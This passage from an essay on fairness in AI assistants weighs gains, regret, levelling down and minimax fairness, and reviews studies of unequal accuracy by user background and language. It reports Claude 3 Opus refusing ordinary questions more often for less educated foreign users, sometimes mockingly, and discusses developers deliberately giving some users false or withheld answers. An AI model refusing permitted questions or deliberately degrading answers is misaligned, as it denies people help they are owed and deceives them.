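where the room to gain is the distance between a person's worst and best outcomes, and each difference is one group's average minus the other's. Both improvement and regret can be equal only if the groups have the same average room to gain.

If the worst outcome is having no assistant and the best is knowing every answer, group A can gain at most 30 points and group B at most 60. When users ask only what they do not know and the assistant is 80% accurate, group A gains 24 points and group B gains 48, leaving them 6 and 12 points short of full knowledge. The differences between the groups, 24 points in gains and 6 in shortfalls, add up to the 30-point difference in their possible gains. A developer could truthfully report that the assistant favours group B by improvement (the points gained) and group A by regret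 (the shortfall).

Mashiat and colleagues found this kind of conflict in records of 3,375 American households that had received one of three homeless services. They measured a service's value by the estimated chance that a household would not need homeless services again within two years. The average possible gain was 7 percentage points for households without children and 4 for those with children. The actual assignments favoured one of these groups when judged by improvement and the other when judged by regret.

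They also show, in a simplified model, that equal gains in points generally conflict with equal percentage gains. If both groups' knowledge grew by a quarter, group A would go from 70 to 87.5, a gain of 17.5 points, and group B from 40 to 50, a gain of 10.

### Equal gains or equal final knowledge

Sen described a similar tension in the theory of welfare. To get the most total happiness from a cake, a person should divide it so that an extra bite would add the same amount of happiness for everyone. This division also makes people equally happy if they all enjoy cake in the same way, but it may not if they differ. Sen was especially concerned about someone who gets less out of every unit of income than others do. Maximizing total happiness gives that person less income as well, which leaves them doubly worse off.

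A developer who tries to maximize the total number of right answers can make the same mistake. When users ask only what they do not know, one more percentage point of accuracy gives group A 0.3 extra right answers per 100 questions and group B 0.6, so improvements for group B add more to the total. But if group B's members could understand only a third of the answers, an extra point would give them only 0.2 more right answers that they understand. The developer would then raise the total more by improving the assistant for group A, and group B would fall further behind because its members already found the answers hard to use.

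Equal gains are a poor ideal because they leave every existing gap in knowledge unchanged, including gaps caused by bad schools. They can also force a developer to hold back help from the people who need it most. For example, if one group were experts who already knew 99% of the answers, no other group could gain more than 1 percentage point.

Equal final knowledge is more attractive, but it may be too much to require of a developer, who is only one of many influences on what people know. Kurtulmuş and Irzık say that justice requires that people have the opportunity to acquire knowledge, not that they actually have it, so a person who could easily find something out but chooses not to has no complaint. But the opportunity is real only if people can understand and evaluate what they find, which takes some scientific and numerical literacy, critical reasoning and familiarity with computers.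 An assistant whose correct answers require a grasp of statistics gives less opportunity to people who were never taught any. A developer can reduce this difference by making the explanations clearer, without changing their accuracy.

Kurtulmuş and Irzık also count questions that people would want answered if they thought of them or knew certain other facts. A tenant who has never heard of rent limits won't ask whether a rent increase is legal. Mudd and Bobadilla observe that privileged people often know when and how to ask the right questions. A developer who calculates all four measures of helpfulness only from the questions users ask will miss this advantage. An assistant could be equally willing to answer two tenants, and equally accurate with both, but help only the one who knew what to ask.

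None of these philosophers argues for equal gains. Mudd and Bobadilla want everyone to have enough, rather than equal, opportunity to take part in acquiring and sharing knowledge. Sen favours equality in basic capabilities, such as meeting one's nutritional needs and taking part in social life, but calls it only a partial guide to what is morally good. Their arguments support judging an assistant by what its answers enable people to do, especially on matters that affect how they live.

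### Choices outside the assistant's control

A critic can object that gain depends as much on users as on the assistant. With an assistant that is 80% accurate, group A gains 10 points if its members adopt every answer, 24 if they ask only what they do not know, and none if they never use it. It seems unfair to blame the developer for these differences.

Equal gains can result from a problem the developer should fix. Suppose both groups ask only what they do not know, but group B's members cannot follow half of the answers. Their gain falls from 48 to 24, the same as group A's. A developer who looked only at gains would conclude that the assistant served both groups equally well.

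The objection is convincing when people freely decide not to use an assistant, but developers influence many of the habits that determine gain. Group A loses 14 right answers by adopting every answer the assistant gives, because its members cannot tell which ones to distrust. Calibrated and informative confidence from the assistant would help them keep more of their own correct beliefs. Whether users can follow an answer also depends on its length, vocabulary and language. A sensible standard would therefore hold developers responsible for the gain a user can get with ordinary effort, not for the gain a group actually gets.

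### Guessing what users know

Gain is also hard to measure, because it compares what users know with what they would have known without the assistant. Sen notes that the benefit of an additional unit of income likewise depends on what would have happened otherwise, while a person's total benefit may be directly observable. A developer can test final knowledge by asking people questions after they have used the assistant. To calculate gain, the developer also needs to know what they knew before, and any error there carries over to the result. If group B's members actually knew 50% beforehand rather than 40%, their gain is 30 points rather than 40.

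Records of conversations cannot supply the missing figure. Hardt and colleagues call a fairness test "oblivious" if it uses only the outcome, the prediction and the person's group. An oblivious test of an assistant would use only whether each answer was right, how confident the assistant was and which group the user belonged to. Two groups could receive equally accurate and equally confident answers even if one group already knew most of them.

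Even a good test measures knowledge only roughly. Kurtulmuş and Irzık point out that counting facts is nearly impossible, and that changing one belief may change others. Learning how to read a dosage label may be worth more than learning ten fertility rates, but a simple test would count the first as one right answer and the second as ten.

Despite these difficulties, a developer can estimate a group's average gain without knowing what each user knew beforehand, by running trials that give the assistant to some people and not to others. These trials can also show which kinds of users benefit. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, recommends studying how automated decisions affect the distribution of welfare within groups as well as between them. Group A's average gain of 10 points, for instance, could hide a serious difference among its members. If half of them knew 90%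 beforehand and half knew 50%, and all of them adopted every answer, the first half would lose 10 points and the second would gain 30.

Guessing becomes a more serious problem if the assistant adjusts its answers to what it infers about a user. If it recognized someone as a member of group B and assumed they needed the basics explained, it would be wrong on the 40% of questions that such users can already answer. It would also judge the person by what other members of the group know, a practice that Viganò and colleagues criticized in risk scores. The assistant could instead ask users what they already know, or give everyone a short answer with an optional explanation.

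## The view that the worst-served group comes first

Equal accuracy and equal helpfulness both set a target for the gap between groups. People who put the worst-served group first judge a design by what it does for the users who fare worst, and do not object to the gap itself.

In the worked example, a developer who cannot improve group B's answers can equalize accuracy only by making 18 of group A's 86 right answers wrong, which does not help group B.

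### The levelling-down objection

Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) named the levelling down objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. If that view is right, removing an inequality is always an improvement in one way, however it happens. Many people find this absurd, because it implies that blinding everyone who can see would be in one way good, since it would remove the inequality between sighted and blind people, even though it would help nobody.

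Parfit does not object to taking from the better-off as such. He imagines that every birth produces twins, one of them blind, and that surgeons transplant one eye from the sighted twin to the other. He is inclined to think this policy justified, because the blind twin gains sight.

Most egalitarians also value things other than equality, so they can say that blinding people would be wrong overall. Parfit replies that this misses the objection, which is that levelling down is not good in any way. Parfit (2012) adds that people should reject a moral theory that gives an implausible account of what makes an outcome better, even if its overall verdicts are acceptable.

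Some egalitarians accept the conclusion. In a passage that Parfit quotes, Larry Temkin says that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is. He would not blind anybody, because "equality is not all that matters". Temkin also maintains, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, that the objection can be resisted. One way is to deny that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. For example, many people think it bad if a mass murderer lives happily and unpunished, even when punishment would benefit no one. Parfit concludes that the objection has great force but is not decisive.

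### How fairness methods level down

Developers can level down without intending to. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among black patients than among white ones. The developer first reclassifies as high risk the black patients whom the system was least sure about calling low risk. This catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. Eventually there are too many false alarms to continue, and the system still misses more cancers among black patients. Many fairness methods then close the gap by moving some white patients from high risk to low risk, which makes the system miss more of their cancers without helping black patients.

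The methods do this because a rule such as "catch the same share of cancers in each group" does not specify what the share should be. Developers usually look for the most accurate system that obeys the rule. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such predictions, so the most accurate solution is usually to raise one group's share and lower the other's.

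The same thing could happen with an assistant that answers 80 of group A's questions and 40 of group B's. A developer could bring both to 60 by refusing 20 of group A's easy questions and answering 20 of group B's hard ones. Group B would get 10 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones. Group A would lose 19 right answers and avoid one wrong one, and neither change would help group B.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They used Fairlearn to enforce three fairness criteria, one at a time, on census data. Each time, the relevant rate rose for the disadvantaged group and fell for the advantaged one. The IBM code produced the same pattern. A standard fairness report would not show the fall, because it gives only the difference between the groups.

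Mittelstadt and colleagues checked whether the disadvantaged group's gain in these tests required the other group's loss. They used minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach a certain level but not to match the others. On the census data, they raised women's rate of favourable predictions as far as the standard method had, without lowering the rate or the accuracy for men. They could also raise women's rate to the men's original rate, but this reduced accuracy more.

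An assistant would need at least two such minimums, because a developer could meet one for truthfulness by having the assistant refuse most questions, or one for the share of questions answered by having it guess. If every group must have at least 80% of its questions answered with at least 85% truthfulness, the assistant in the worked example fails for group B, where truthfulness at that share is 72.5%, and the developer would have to improve the answers.

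### Why spoiling answers is worse than refusing loans

If a lender has money for only 100 loans, one fewer for group A means one more for group B. Answers are not scarce in this way, since telling someone in Leeds the right fertility rate takes nothing from someone in Lagos. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that it is typically inappropriate to take goods of this kind, such as accurate cancer screening, from an advantaged group.

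Bail decisions are not always scarce either, but changing one may still benefit somebody. A judge who releases more defendants from one group to even out error rates at least frees those defendants, which is a benefit to weigh against the harm. A person who receives a false answer gets no such benefit, although a wrong fertility rate is less serious than a night in jail. Rejected borrowers also know they were rejected and can try another lender, whereas a user who believes a false figure has no reason to look elsewhere.

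Spoiling answers is also dishonest. The 14 wrong answers group A already gets are honest mistakes, but the 18 new ones would be lies, because the assistant would have the right answer and assert a wrong one. The developer could avoid the lies by removing facts from the training data, but that would destroy useful knowledge to improve a statistic.

Withholding answers avoids new falsehoods, but it can harm group A even more. To bring group A's truthfulness down to 68%, the assistant would have to withhold 56 of its 86 right answers while still giving all 14 wrong ones. If it withheld only 18, each group would receive 68 right answers, but truthfulness would be 83% for group A and 68% for group B.

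Developers' rules also give a reason not to spoil answers. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency require a model to be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. A spoiled answer breaks this rule, and so does "I don't know" when the assistant does know. The assistant could refuse and honestly give the user's group as the reason, but few developers would want to defend that.

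Equality between groups is not one of the five values. The closest is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and gives a reason to improve group B's answers. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that says a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides" what people really want or what a future society should choose. An assistant that secretly gave some users worse answers to make society more equal would be doing something similar.

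Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally ranks ethics above helpfulness when the two conflict. A deliberate falsehood is unethical as well as unhelpful, so a developer who follows that ranking could not justify telling one as a small loss of helpfulness.

### Priority and minimax fairness

Parfit's alternative to equality is the Priority View, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He compares the worse off to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Helping badly off people is urgent because of how badly off they are, whether or not others are doing better. On this view, levelling down is not good in any respect.

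Suppose that the developer can choose between four designs for two groups of equal size:

| Design | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 86% | 68% | 18 points | 77% |
| Spoiled answers for A | 68% | 68% | 0 | 68% |
| General upgrade | 95% | 70% | 25 points | 82.5% |
| Training effort moved from A to B | 80% | 72% | 8 points | 76% |

A developer who cared only about the gap would spoil group A's answers, and one who cared only about the average would choose the upgrade. On the Priority View, the choice depends on how much extra weight group B gets. Compared with the upgrade, moving training effort gives group B 2 more right answers per 100 questions and group A 15 fewer. Moving the effort is better only if a right answer for group B counts more than 7.5 times as much as one for group A. Parfit gives no formula for the weight and says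 people must use their judgement.

Minimax fairness gives the worst-served group absolute priority. It requires choosing the model whose highest group error rate is lowest. Here that means moving the training effort, because group B's error rate is then 28%. A similar principle in political philosophy, John Rawls's difference principle, requires a society to make its worst-off group as well off as possible. Parfit describes Rawls's principle as an extreme version of the Priority View.

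Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, show that no group does worse under minimax fairness than under equal error rates. Suppose an available model has the same error rate, g, for every group. The minimax model makes the highest group error rate as low as possible, so no group's error rate under it can be above g. A developer could therefore build an equal-error model by starting with the minimax model and deliberately adding errors for the groups it serves better.

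But the basic minimax rule does not forbid levelling down. If group B is stuck at 68%, the original assistant and the spoiled one both have a highest error rate of 32%, so the rule ranks them equally. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) proposes a stricter rule that breaks such ties by minimizing the second-highest error rate, and so on, which ranks the original assistant higher. Parfit found the same ambiguity in Rawls, who gives three incompatible answers in his book about gains to the better-off that do not affect the worst-off. Parfit argues that Rawls's real view is that such gains are good.

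### How developers train a minimax model

Diana and colleagues treat training as a game between a learner, which chooses models, and a regulator, which decides how much each group counts.

1. The regulator gives each group a weight equal to its share of the data.
2. The learner finds the model with the lowest weighted error.
3. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × the group's error rate), where η is a step size, so that badly served groups count for more.
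4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The final system uses one of the resulting models, chosen at random, for each prediction.

Suppose the learner can choose only from the four designs above, and η is 1. The learner begins with the general upgrade, which has the lowest average error. Group A's error rate is then 5% and group B's is 30%, so the ratio of group B's weight to group A's grows by a factor of e^0.25, or about 1.28, each round. After nine rounds this ratio exceeds 7.5, and the learner switches to the design that moves training effort to group B. After 100 rounds, 91 of the 100 models have that design.

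With K groups, the method gets within ε of the lowest possible maximum error after ln K/(2ε²) rounds. For two groups and a margin of one percentage point, that is about 3,500 rounds. Each round trains a new model, which is practical for a small statistical model but not for a large assistant. The proof also assumes that the learner can always find the best model for the current weights, which is not generally true of language models. The amount and quality of data on the smallest group limit how reliable the error estimates are for new cases.

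*OxonFair* (2024) notes that minimax training can produce models indistinguishable from those produced by ordinary training. For instance, if a model already fits every training example, no group has any training error for reweighting to reduce.

Diana and colleagues also offer a less extreme version, which minimizes overall error while keeping every group's error rate below a chosen cap. With a cap of 28%, the developer in the example must move training effort to group B, for an average error of 24%. With a cap of 30%, the developer can choose the general upgrade, for an average error of 17.5%. Allowing a slightly higher error rate for the worst-served group can thus greatly reduce errors for everyone else.

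### Which group is the worst served

A developer who gives priority to the worst-served group first has to identify it, and different measures can pick out different groups. Suppose that three groups ask only what they do not know and adopt the answers:

| Group | Prior knowledge | Accuracy | Gain | Final knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 90% | 80% | 8 points | 98% |
| Speakers of a less common language | 70% | 50% | 15 points | 85% |
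| People who left school early | 20% | 70% | 56 points | 76% |

Which group is worst served depends on the measure. The language group has the lowest accuracy, the specialists gain the least, and the early school-leavers have the lowest final knowledge. Minimax fairness is usually applied to error rates, so it would direct effort to the language group. Raising accuracy by 10 points would give that group 3 more right answers per 100 questions, but it would give the early school-leavers 8 more.

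Gain is a bad measure of which group is worst served. Even with perfect answers, the specialists would gain at most 10 points, so they would still be the "worst-served" group. Final knowledge is closer to what Parfit has in mind, because it measures how well off people end up. But he is concerned with people's lives, and a group that knows little about the tested subjects may be well off in other ways.

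Parfit also distinguishes being worse off from having more urgent needs. He imagines a choice between slightly relieving a painful illness that sometimes strikes the rich and paying for seaside holidays for the poor, who would benefit more. He thinks it is not absurd to choose to relieve the illness, but says this gives priority to needs and not to the people who are worse off. An assistant's developer faces a similar choice between a rich patient's question about a dose and a poor student's question about a football score. Prioritizing by urgency has a practical advantage, because the developer can often judge it from the question without knowing who is asking.

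### When the gap itself does harm

Egalitarians can reply that absolute levels of knowledge are not all that matters, because people in a contest gain by knowing more than their rivals. Suppose one applicant from each group competes for a job by answering a single question with the assistant's help. If only one is right, that person gets the job, and otherwise a coin toss decides. With the original assistant, group B's applicant wins 41% of the time. After the general upgrade, group B gets better answers, but its applicant wins only 37.5% of the time. If the developer spoils group A's answers, that applicant's chance rises to 50%.

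The levelling-down objection does not apply to this case, because group B's applicant benefits when group A's answers get worse. Parfit would say the inequality is bad because of its effects, which can also include envy, conflict and power over others. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that removing an entrenched advantage can be justified when people compete for scarce opportunities such as jobs and university places. The argument also applies to some disputes, such as one between a landlord and a tenant who both ask an assistant about rent law.

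The argument does not generally justify spoiling answers. A developer rarely knows whether someone wants a fact for a contest or for personal use, and a patient who gets the right dose does not usually harm anyone else. Even in a contest, false answers can hurt third parties, such as medical students' future patients. An examination board could instead ban assistants for every candidate, which would remove the advantage without deceiving anyone.

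Openly withholding a service can sometimes help the disadvantaged group. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Benton County in Oregon suspended all marriage licences until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. The county intended the suspension to be temporary and to hasten equal rights. By contrast, when a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all to avoid integrating them. A developer who delayed an assistant's launch until it worked well in Yorùbá would be acting more like Benton County, provided the delay led to better answers in Yorùbá.

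## Whether accuracy gaps come from harder questions or from unequal treatment

An assistant can be less accurate for one group of users because their questions are harder for it, or because it answers the same questions worse when they ask. Equal accuracy, calibration, helpfulness and priority for the worst-served group are all reasons to object to worse answers to the same questions. These criteria conflict mainly when the gap comes from harder questions.

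Suppose an assistant has stored a few facts about each of two people, and when they ask it the same question in the same words, it answers one correctly and the other wrongly. Difficulty cannot explain the difference. The assistant can evidently produce the right answer, so its developer could make it ignore the stored facts without making anyone's answers worse. Calibration does not justify the gap either, because by Long's test the person who gets the wrong answer has a reason to wish they belonged to the other group, even if the assistant accurately reports lower confidence to them.

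When one group asks harder questions, as in the two-group example, the developer may need new data or a better model to close the gap. Until then, accuracy differs between the groups, and under the impossibility theorems the developer must choose between calibration and balance. Researchers try to distinguish harder questions from unequal treatment by changing one thing at a time: who asks, how they phrase the question, which language they use, or what they ask about.

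### The same question with different biographies

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) kept the questions the same and varied only the short user biography placed before each one. Of the 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 817 came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 1,000 came from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues presented the paper at the AAAI conference in January 2026, but the models they tested (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3 8B) date from 2023 and 2024.

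The main test gave the models biographies of four imaginary users. Sharon is a neuroscientist from Boston, and Anika is an astrophysicist from Mumbai who writes imperfect English. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, and Alexei, from a Russian village, both had little schooling, and Alexei also writes imperfect English. As a control, the team asked every question without a biography. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated users and for the non-native speakers than in the control. On SciQ, Claude was significantly less accurate for both less educated users, while GPT-4's small drops in accuracy were not significant.

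Another test used pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and nearly the same wording, so that the two users in a pair differed only in education:

| Questions answered correctly | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6% | 94.1% | 94.8% | 91.7% | 69.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2% | 76.5% | 77.4% | 74.1% | 66.2% |
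| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0% | 79.9% | 80.4% | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7% | 67.4% | 77.0% | 74.3% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1% | 48.5% | 48.4% | 45.7% | 50.1% |

On the science questions, Claude's accuracy was 2.4 points lower for the less educated American user than for the educated one, while the same gap for Iranian users was 25.5 points. Claude was no less accurate for the educated Iranian user than for the educated American. The large drop therefore came from the combination of less education and Iranian nationality, and a developer who tested the two traits separately could have missed it.

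Llama 3's results are harder to interpret. Its accuracy on SciQ fell by 21 points even for the educated American, so much of its loss probably came from having any biography in the prompt. On TruthfulQA, it did better with every biography than without one. GPT-4 lost less than 1 point on SciQ and less than 2 on TruthfulQA for any user. But in a separate test with other biographies, it lost 2–3 points on SciQ for less educated users from the United States, Iran and China alike.

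### Refusals and role-play

Claude 3 Opus also refused 10.9% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a biography and 3.0% of those from less educated Americans. GPT-4 almost never refused anyone. When asked which type of bomb releases a much larger share of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do, Claude refused to tell a Russian villager but correctly answered "nuclear bombs" when given no biography. The team read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of those to less educated users and under 1% of those to highly educated ones. In one, Claude called the question "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

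The accuracy figures count refusals as incorrect, so they mix falsehoods with withheld answers. The refusal rates are averaged over several users and both question sets, so subtracting them from the Iranian user's 26-point loss would not show how many extra falsehoods that user received. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may be partly responsible. Raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that match their own beliefs, and a model may learn to withhold answers from people it might mislead. They did not test either explanation.

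The study may also overstate what real users experience. A language model wrote most of the user biographies, and the team acknowledges that they contain stereotypes. Every question was in English, and few real users describe themselves before asking a factual question. Some of Claude's replies also read as though it was playing the user. Asked about investing, it said that people in "my village" do not worry about such complicated matters. A model playing the user may give the answer it predicts that user would give. This is different from treating the user as less deserving of a good answer, but it would mislead a real user just as badly.

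### How an assistant learns who is asking

Two studies from January 2026 show that the result of such a test depends heavily on how the user's identity is signalled to the model. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,666 questions and signalled the user's age, gender or race in six ways. Four of these put a name or an explicit statement in either the user's message or the system prompt, which holds instructions that users normally don't see. The other two used earlier conversations, which came either from real people or from a language model.

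The team made 24 comparisons for each type of signal, one for each combination of eight tasks and three traits. Explicit statements in the user's message led to significant differences between groups in 20 comparisons, real conversations in 9, and names in the system prompt in only 1. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' biographies resemble the explicit statements, but an assistant more commonly has an earlier conversation to go on. Another type of signal led to the same differences as real conversations in only 2 of those 9 comparisons.

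Most of the tasks called for advice or judgement, but in one the models had to say whether each of 500 medical claims was true. Results on that task differed significantly between groups in 6 of 18 combinations of signal and trait, so factual accuracy sometimes depended on the asker too. The models, which included Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o mini, are old by current standards.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, and two small open models. They sent 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and the law, in cases where the right advice did not depend on the user's race or gender. They signalled race through names, explicit labels, earlier conversations or African American English.

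The direction of the gap often changed with the signal. On identical questions, GPT-5.2's legal advice favoured black users under some signals and white users under others. For each of nine combinations of model and task, the team noted which group most signals favoured. A test with only one type of signal would have shown a gap favouring the other group 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. So a developer who tests an assistant with names alone and finds no gap has learned little about how it treats people who reveal their background in other ways.

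A model can also treat members of a group differently without identifying them as members. When Tonneau and colleagues asked OLMo 2, one of the small models, to guess the race of users who wrote in African American English, it never guessed that they were black. Yet its advice changed more with dialect than any other model's did. Telling a model to disregard race would not remove a difference that comes from the user's wording.

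### The same request in different words

Dialect and non-native English fall between the two explanations, because the wording of a request changes while the request itself stays the same. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) started from Chinese requests that people had sent to chatbots, mostly for help with writing. They had a language model translate each request into English at several levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. Another model graded the replies from 1 to 5.

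The team rated the fluency of users' requests on five scales from 1 to 4, covering content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling. Each extra point on a scale was associated with a reply that scored 0.04–0.14 points higher. A model ten times larger gave replies that scored about 0.21 points higher, so making a request one point more fluent on several scales could matter as much as using a much larger model. The replies mirrored users' weak organization and narrow vocabulary, but not their spelling mistakes.

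Part of this gap may come from harder questions. A request that scores low on content is vague and can leave out details the model needs. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this is noise, and the remedy is for the assistant to ask a clarifying question. Misspelling a word usually removes no information, so a worse reply to a misspelled request is closer to unequal treatment. The grades measured overall quality, not truth, and correlated only moderately with human grades (0.55). Zhou and colleagues therefore give a reason to expect less accurate answers for less fluent users but do not measure how many more falsehoods those users receive.

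### Truthfulness in different languages

Translating a question changes its wording but not its correct answer. Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, had professionals translate TruthfulQA into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. On average, six open models trained to follow instructions answered 76.5% of the questions truthfully in English, 72.2% in Spanish, 69.1% in Catalan, 67.1% in Galician and 55.1% in Basque, which has the least training text of the five. The gap between English and Basque was 11 points for the best model, Gemma 2 27B, and 30 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

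These results depend on how the tester treats abstention. Six other models without instruction training appeared more truthful in Spanish (51.7%) than in English (46.3%). TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a truthful reply, and these models gave such uninformative replies more often in Spanish. A tester who looked only at the truthfulness score would have concluded that Spanish speakers got better answers.

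Calvo Figueras and colleagues also split the questions by subject. Some are about universal facts, such as why chameleons change colour, and others depend on a place or time, such as American law on flag burning. The instruction-trained models were more truthful about universal facts in every language. A benchmark of only universal facts would therefore overstate how truthful assistants are to people who ask about local laws and customs.

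For widely used languages, the gap can be small or reversed. *BrainBench* (2026) reports average accuracy of 66.6% in English and 64.0% in Chinese on commonsense questions, though Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6 points higher in Chinese. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* reports no significant difference between the Persian and English versions of its test. The test could reliably detect a gap of 5–6 points but not a smaller one, and Grok 4's results are consistent with an English advantage of up to 6 points.

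### Confidence in African languages

An assistant that is less accurate in some languages could still warn users by being less confident when it is wrong. Grimbly's study of 16 African languages tested whether models' confidence is reliable enough to do this. Its main test gave seven open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Aya families 500 four-option exam questions, professionally translated from English. The models were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one 82% of the time in English and 60% of the time in the African languages.

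Grimbly measured in two ways how much of this gap remains when the English questions are as hard as the African-language ones. One method gives the harder English questions more weight until accuracy in English falls to the level in the African languages. The other scores each English question by how often up to 5,226 other models got it wrong, sorts the questions into ten difficulty bands, measures confidence in each band for both sets of languages, and averages the results.

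| Comparison | English advantage in ranking right answers above wrong ones |
|---|---|
| All questions | 22 points |
| English reweighted to match African accuracy | about 0 |
| Equal difficulty in English | 12–20 points |

The range in the last row comes from using different difficulty scores and band weights. Between 54% and 91% of the original gap remains at equal English difficulty, but this doesn't prove that confidence works worse in African languages, because a question that is easy in English can be hard for the model in Ewe or Wolof. In the four easiest bands, accuracy was still 46–56 points lower in the African languages. Confidence also ranks answers poorly on hard questions in English, so the same weakness would appear in Ewe if the Ewe questions were simply harder for the model.

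To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need questions that the models answer correctly about equally often in both languages, and well above the rate of guessing. Grimbly found equal accuracy mainly on the hardest questions, where the models were close to guessing in both languages and confidence was of little use. Across models and bands of difficulty, the gap in confidence closely followed the gap in accuracy (correlation 0.86). This fits the view that the translated questions are harder, but it does not rule out weaker confidence.

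Machine-translating the African-language questions back into English raised accuracy by 9 points and closed about a quarter of the gap that remained at equal difficulty, so part of that gap comes from the model's trouble understanding the questions.

### The cost of matching English error rates

Under either explanation, equalizing error rates would require the model to refuse more questions from the group it answers less accurately. Grimbly calculated the share of questions a model could answer in each African language, starting with those it was surest of, without exceeding its error rate when it answers everything in English. The average share was 7.6% (95% interval 5.1–10.4%), and Swahili had the highest, at about 20%.

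Low accuracy explains about half of this shortfall. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, gets 69% of the questions right in English and 34% in the African languages. If its confidence separated right from wrong answers perfectly, it could answer 49 of every 100 African-language questions, 34 correctly and 15 incorrectly, and match its English error rate of about 31%. With its actual confidence, it can answer about 5 at that error rate. Across all seven models, perfect separation would allow 50.8% of the questions to be answered.

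Recalibration does not raise the share of questions a model can answer at a given error rate. Grimbly adjusted each model's confidence separately for each language, and the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy fell from 43 points to about 5. But the adjustment did not change how the answers ranked by confidence, so the model could still answer only 7.5% of the questions. The adjusted models would satisfy someone who puts calibration first, but they would still give a Wolof speaker almost no answers at that error rate.

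The figure comes from small models answering multiple-choice questions, and Grimbly chose each threshold after seeing which answers were right. A developer who had to choose the threshold in advance would find it harder to guarantee the error rate.

### Facts that appear only once in training

Some questions are hard in every language because the answer barely appears in the training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, 2023) proves that errors about such facts are unavoidable when the facts are arbitrary and the model is a base model, which has learned to imitate its training text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. An arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, is one that nobody could work out from other facts.

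The argument starts with counting. Suppose that 1,000 training documents each state one fact, and that 200 of these facts appear in only one document. By a statistical method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed, the chance that the next document will state a fact missing from the first 1,000 is about 200/1,000, or 20%. A base model that matches how often real documents state new facts must therefore also produce statements it has never seen about 20% of the time. But it cannot tell which unseen statements are true. For every true birthday there are hundreds of false ones, so nearly all of these statements will be false. In general,

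share of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small statistical error,

where the share of facts seen once is the number of such facts divided by the number of documents.

Here, "calibration" means that the model produces statements about as often as they occur in real text, whereas so far it has meant that the model is right 80% of the time when it reports a confidence of 0.8. An assistant can escape the bound by refusing to state facts it has seen too rarely, which makes it miscalibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense but can make it more truthful. It can also say "I am 20% sure" and be perfectly calibrated in the earlier sense. The theorem gives no reason to expect errors on facts that appear many times, or on facts that follow a rule, such as those of arithmetic.

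For user groups, the theorem suggests that a base model will give more false answers to people who ask about places with little documentation. Suppose the share of facts seen once is 5% for British statistics and 40% for Nigerian ones. If the model is calibrated on each subject separately, a stronger assumption than the theorem makes, at least about 5% of its statements about British statistics and 40% of those about Nigerian statistics will be false. Training the assistant to abstain would reduce the falsehoods, but it would then refuse more questions about Nigeria than about Britain, so the inequality would move from truthfulness to the share of questions answered. Adding the missing facts to the training data many times over, or letting the assistant look them up, would reduce both problems.

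The results on Nigerian statistics fit this account, although nobody has counted how often each figure appears in the training data. The models did about as badly on questions about the 2006 census (9.2% right) as on those from the 2024 health survey (8.6%), even though the census figures had been public for much longer. They did far better (59.8%) on questions about how the statistical system works, such as what an abbreviation stands for. Afolabi and colleagues suspect that the form of the data matters, since the figures are in tables inside PDF reports while models are trained mostly on prose. They also found no advantage for the United States over Britain, despite its much larger presence online. Once a country's figures appear often enough in the training data, further repetition may do little to improve accuracy.

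### How much each explanation can claim

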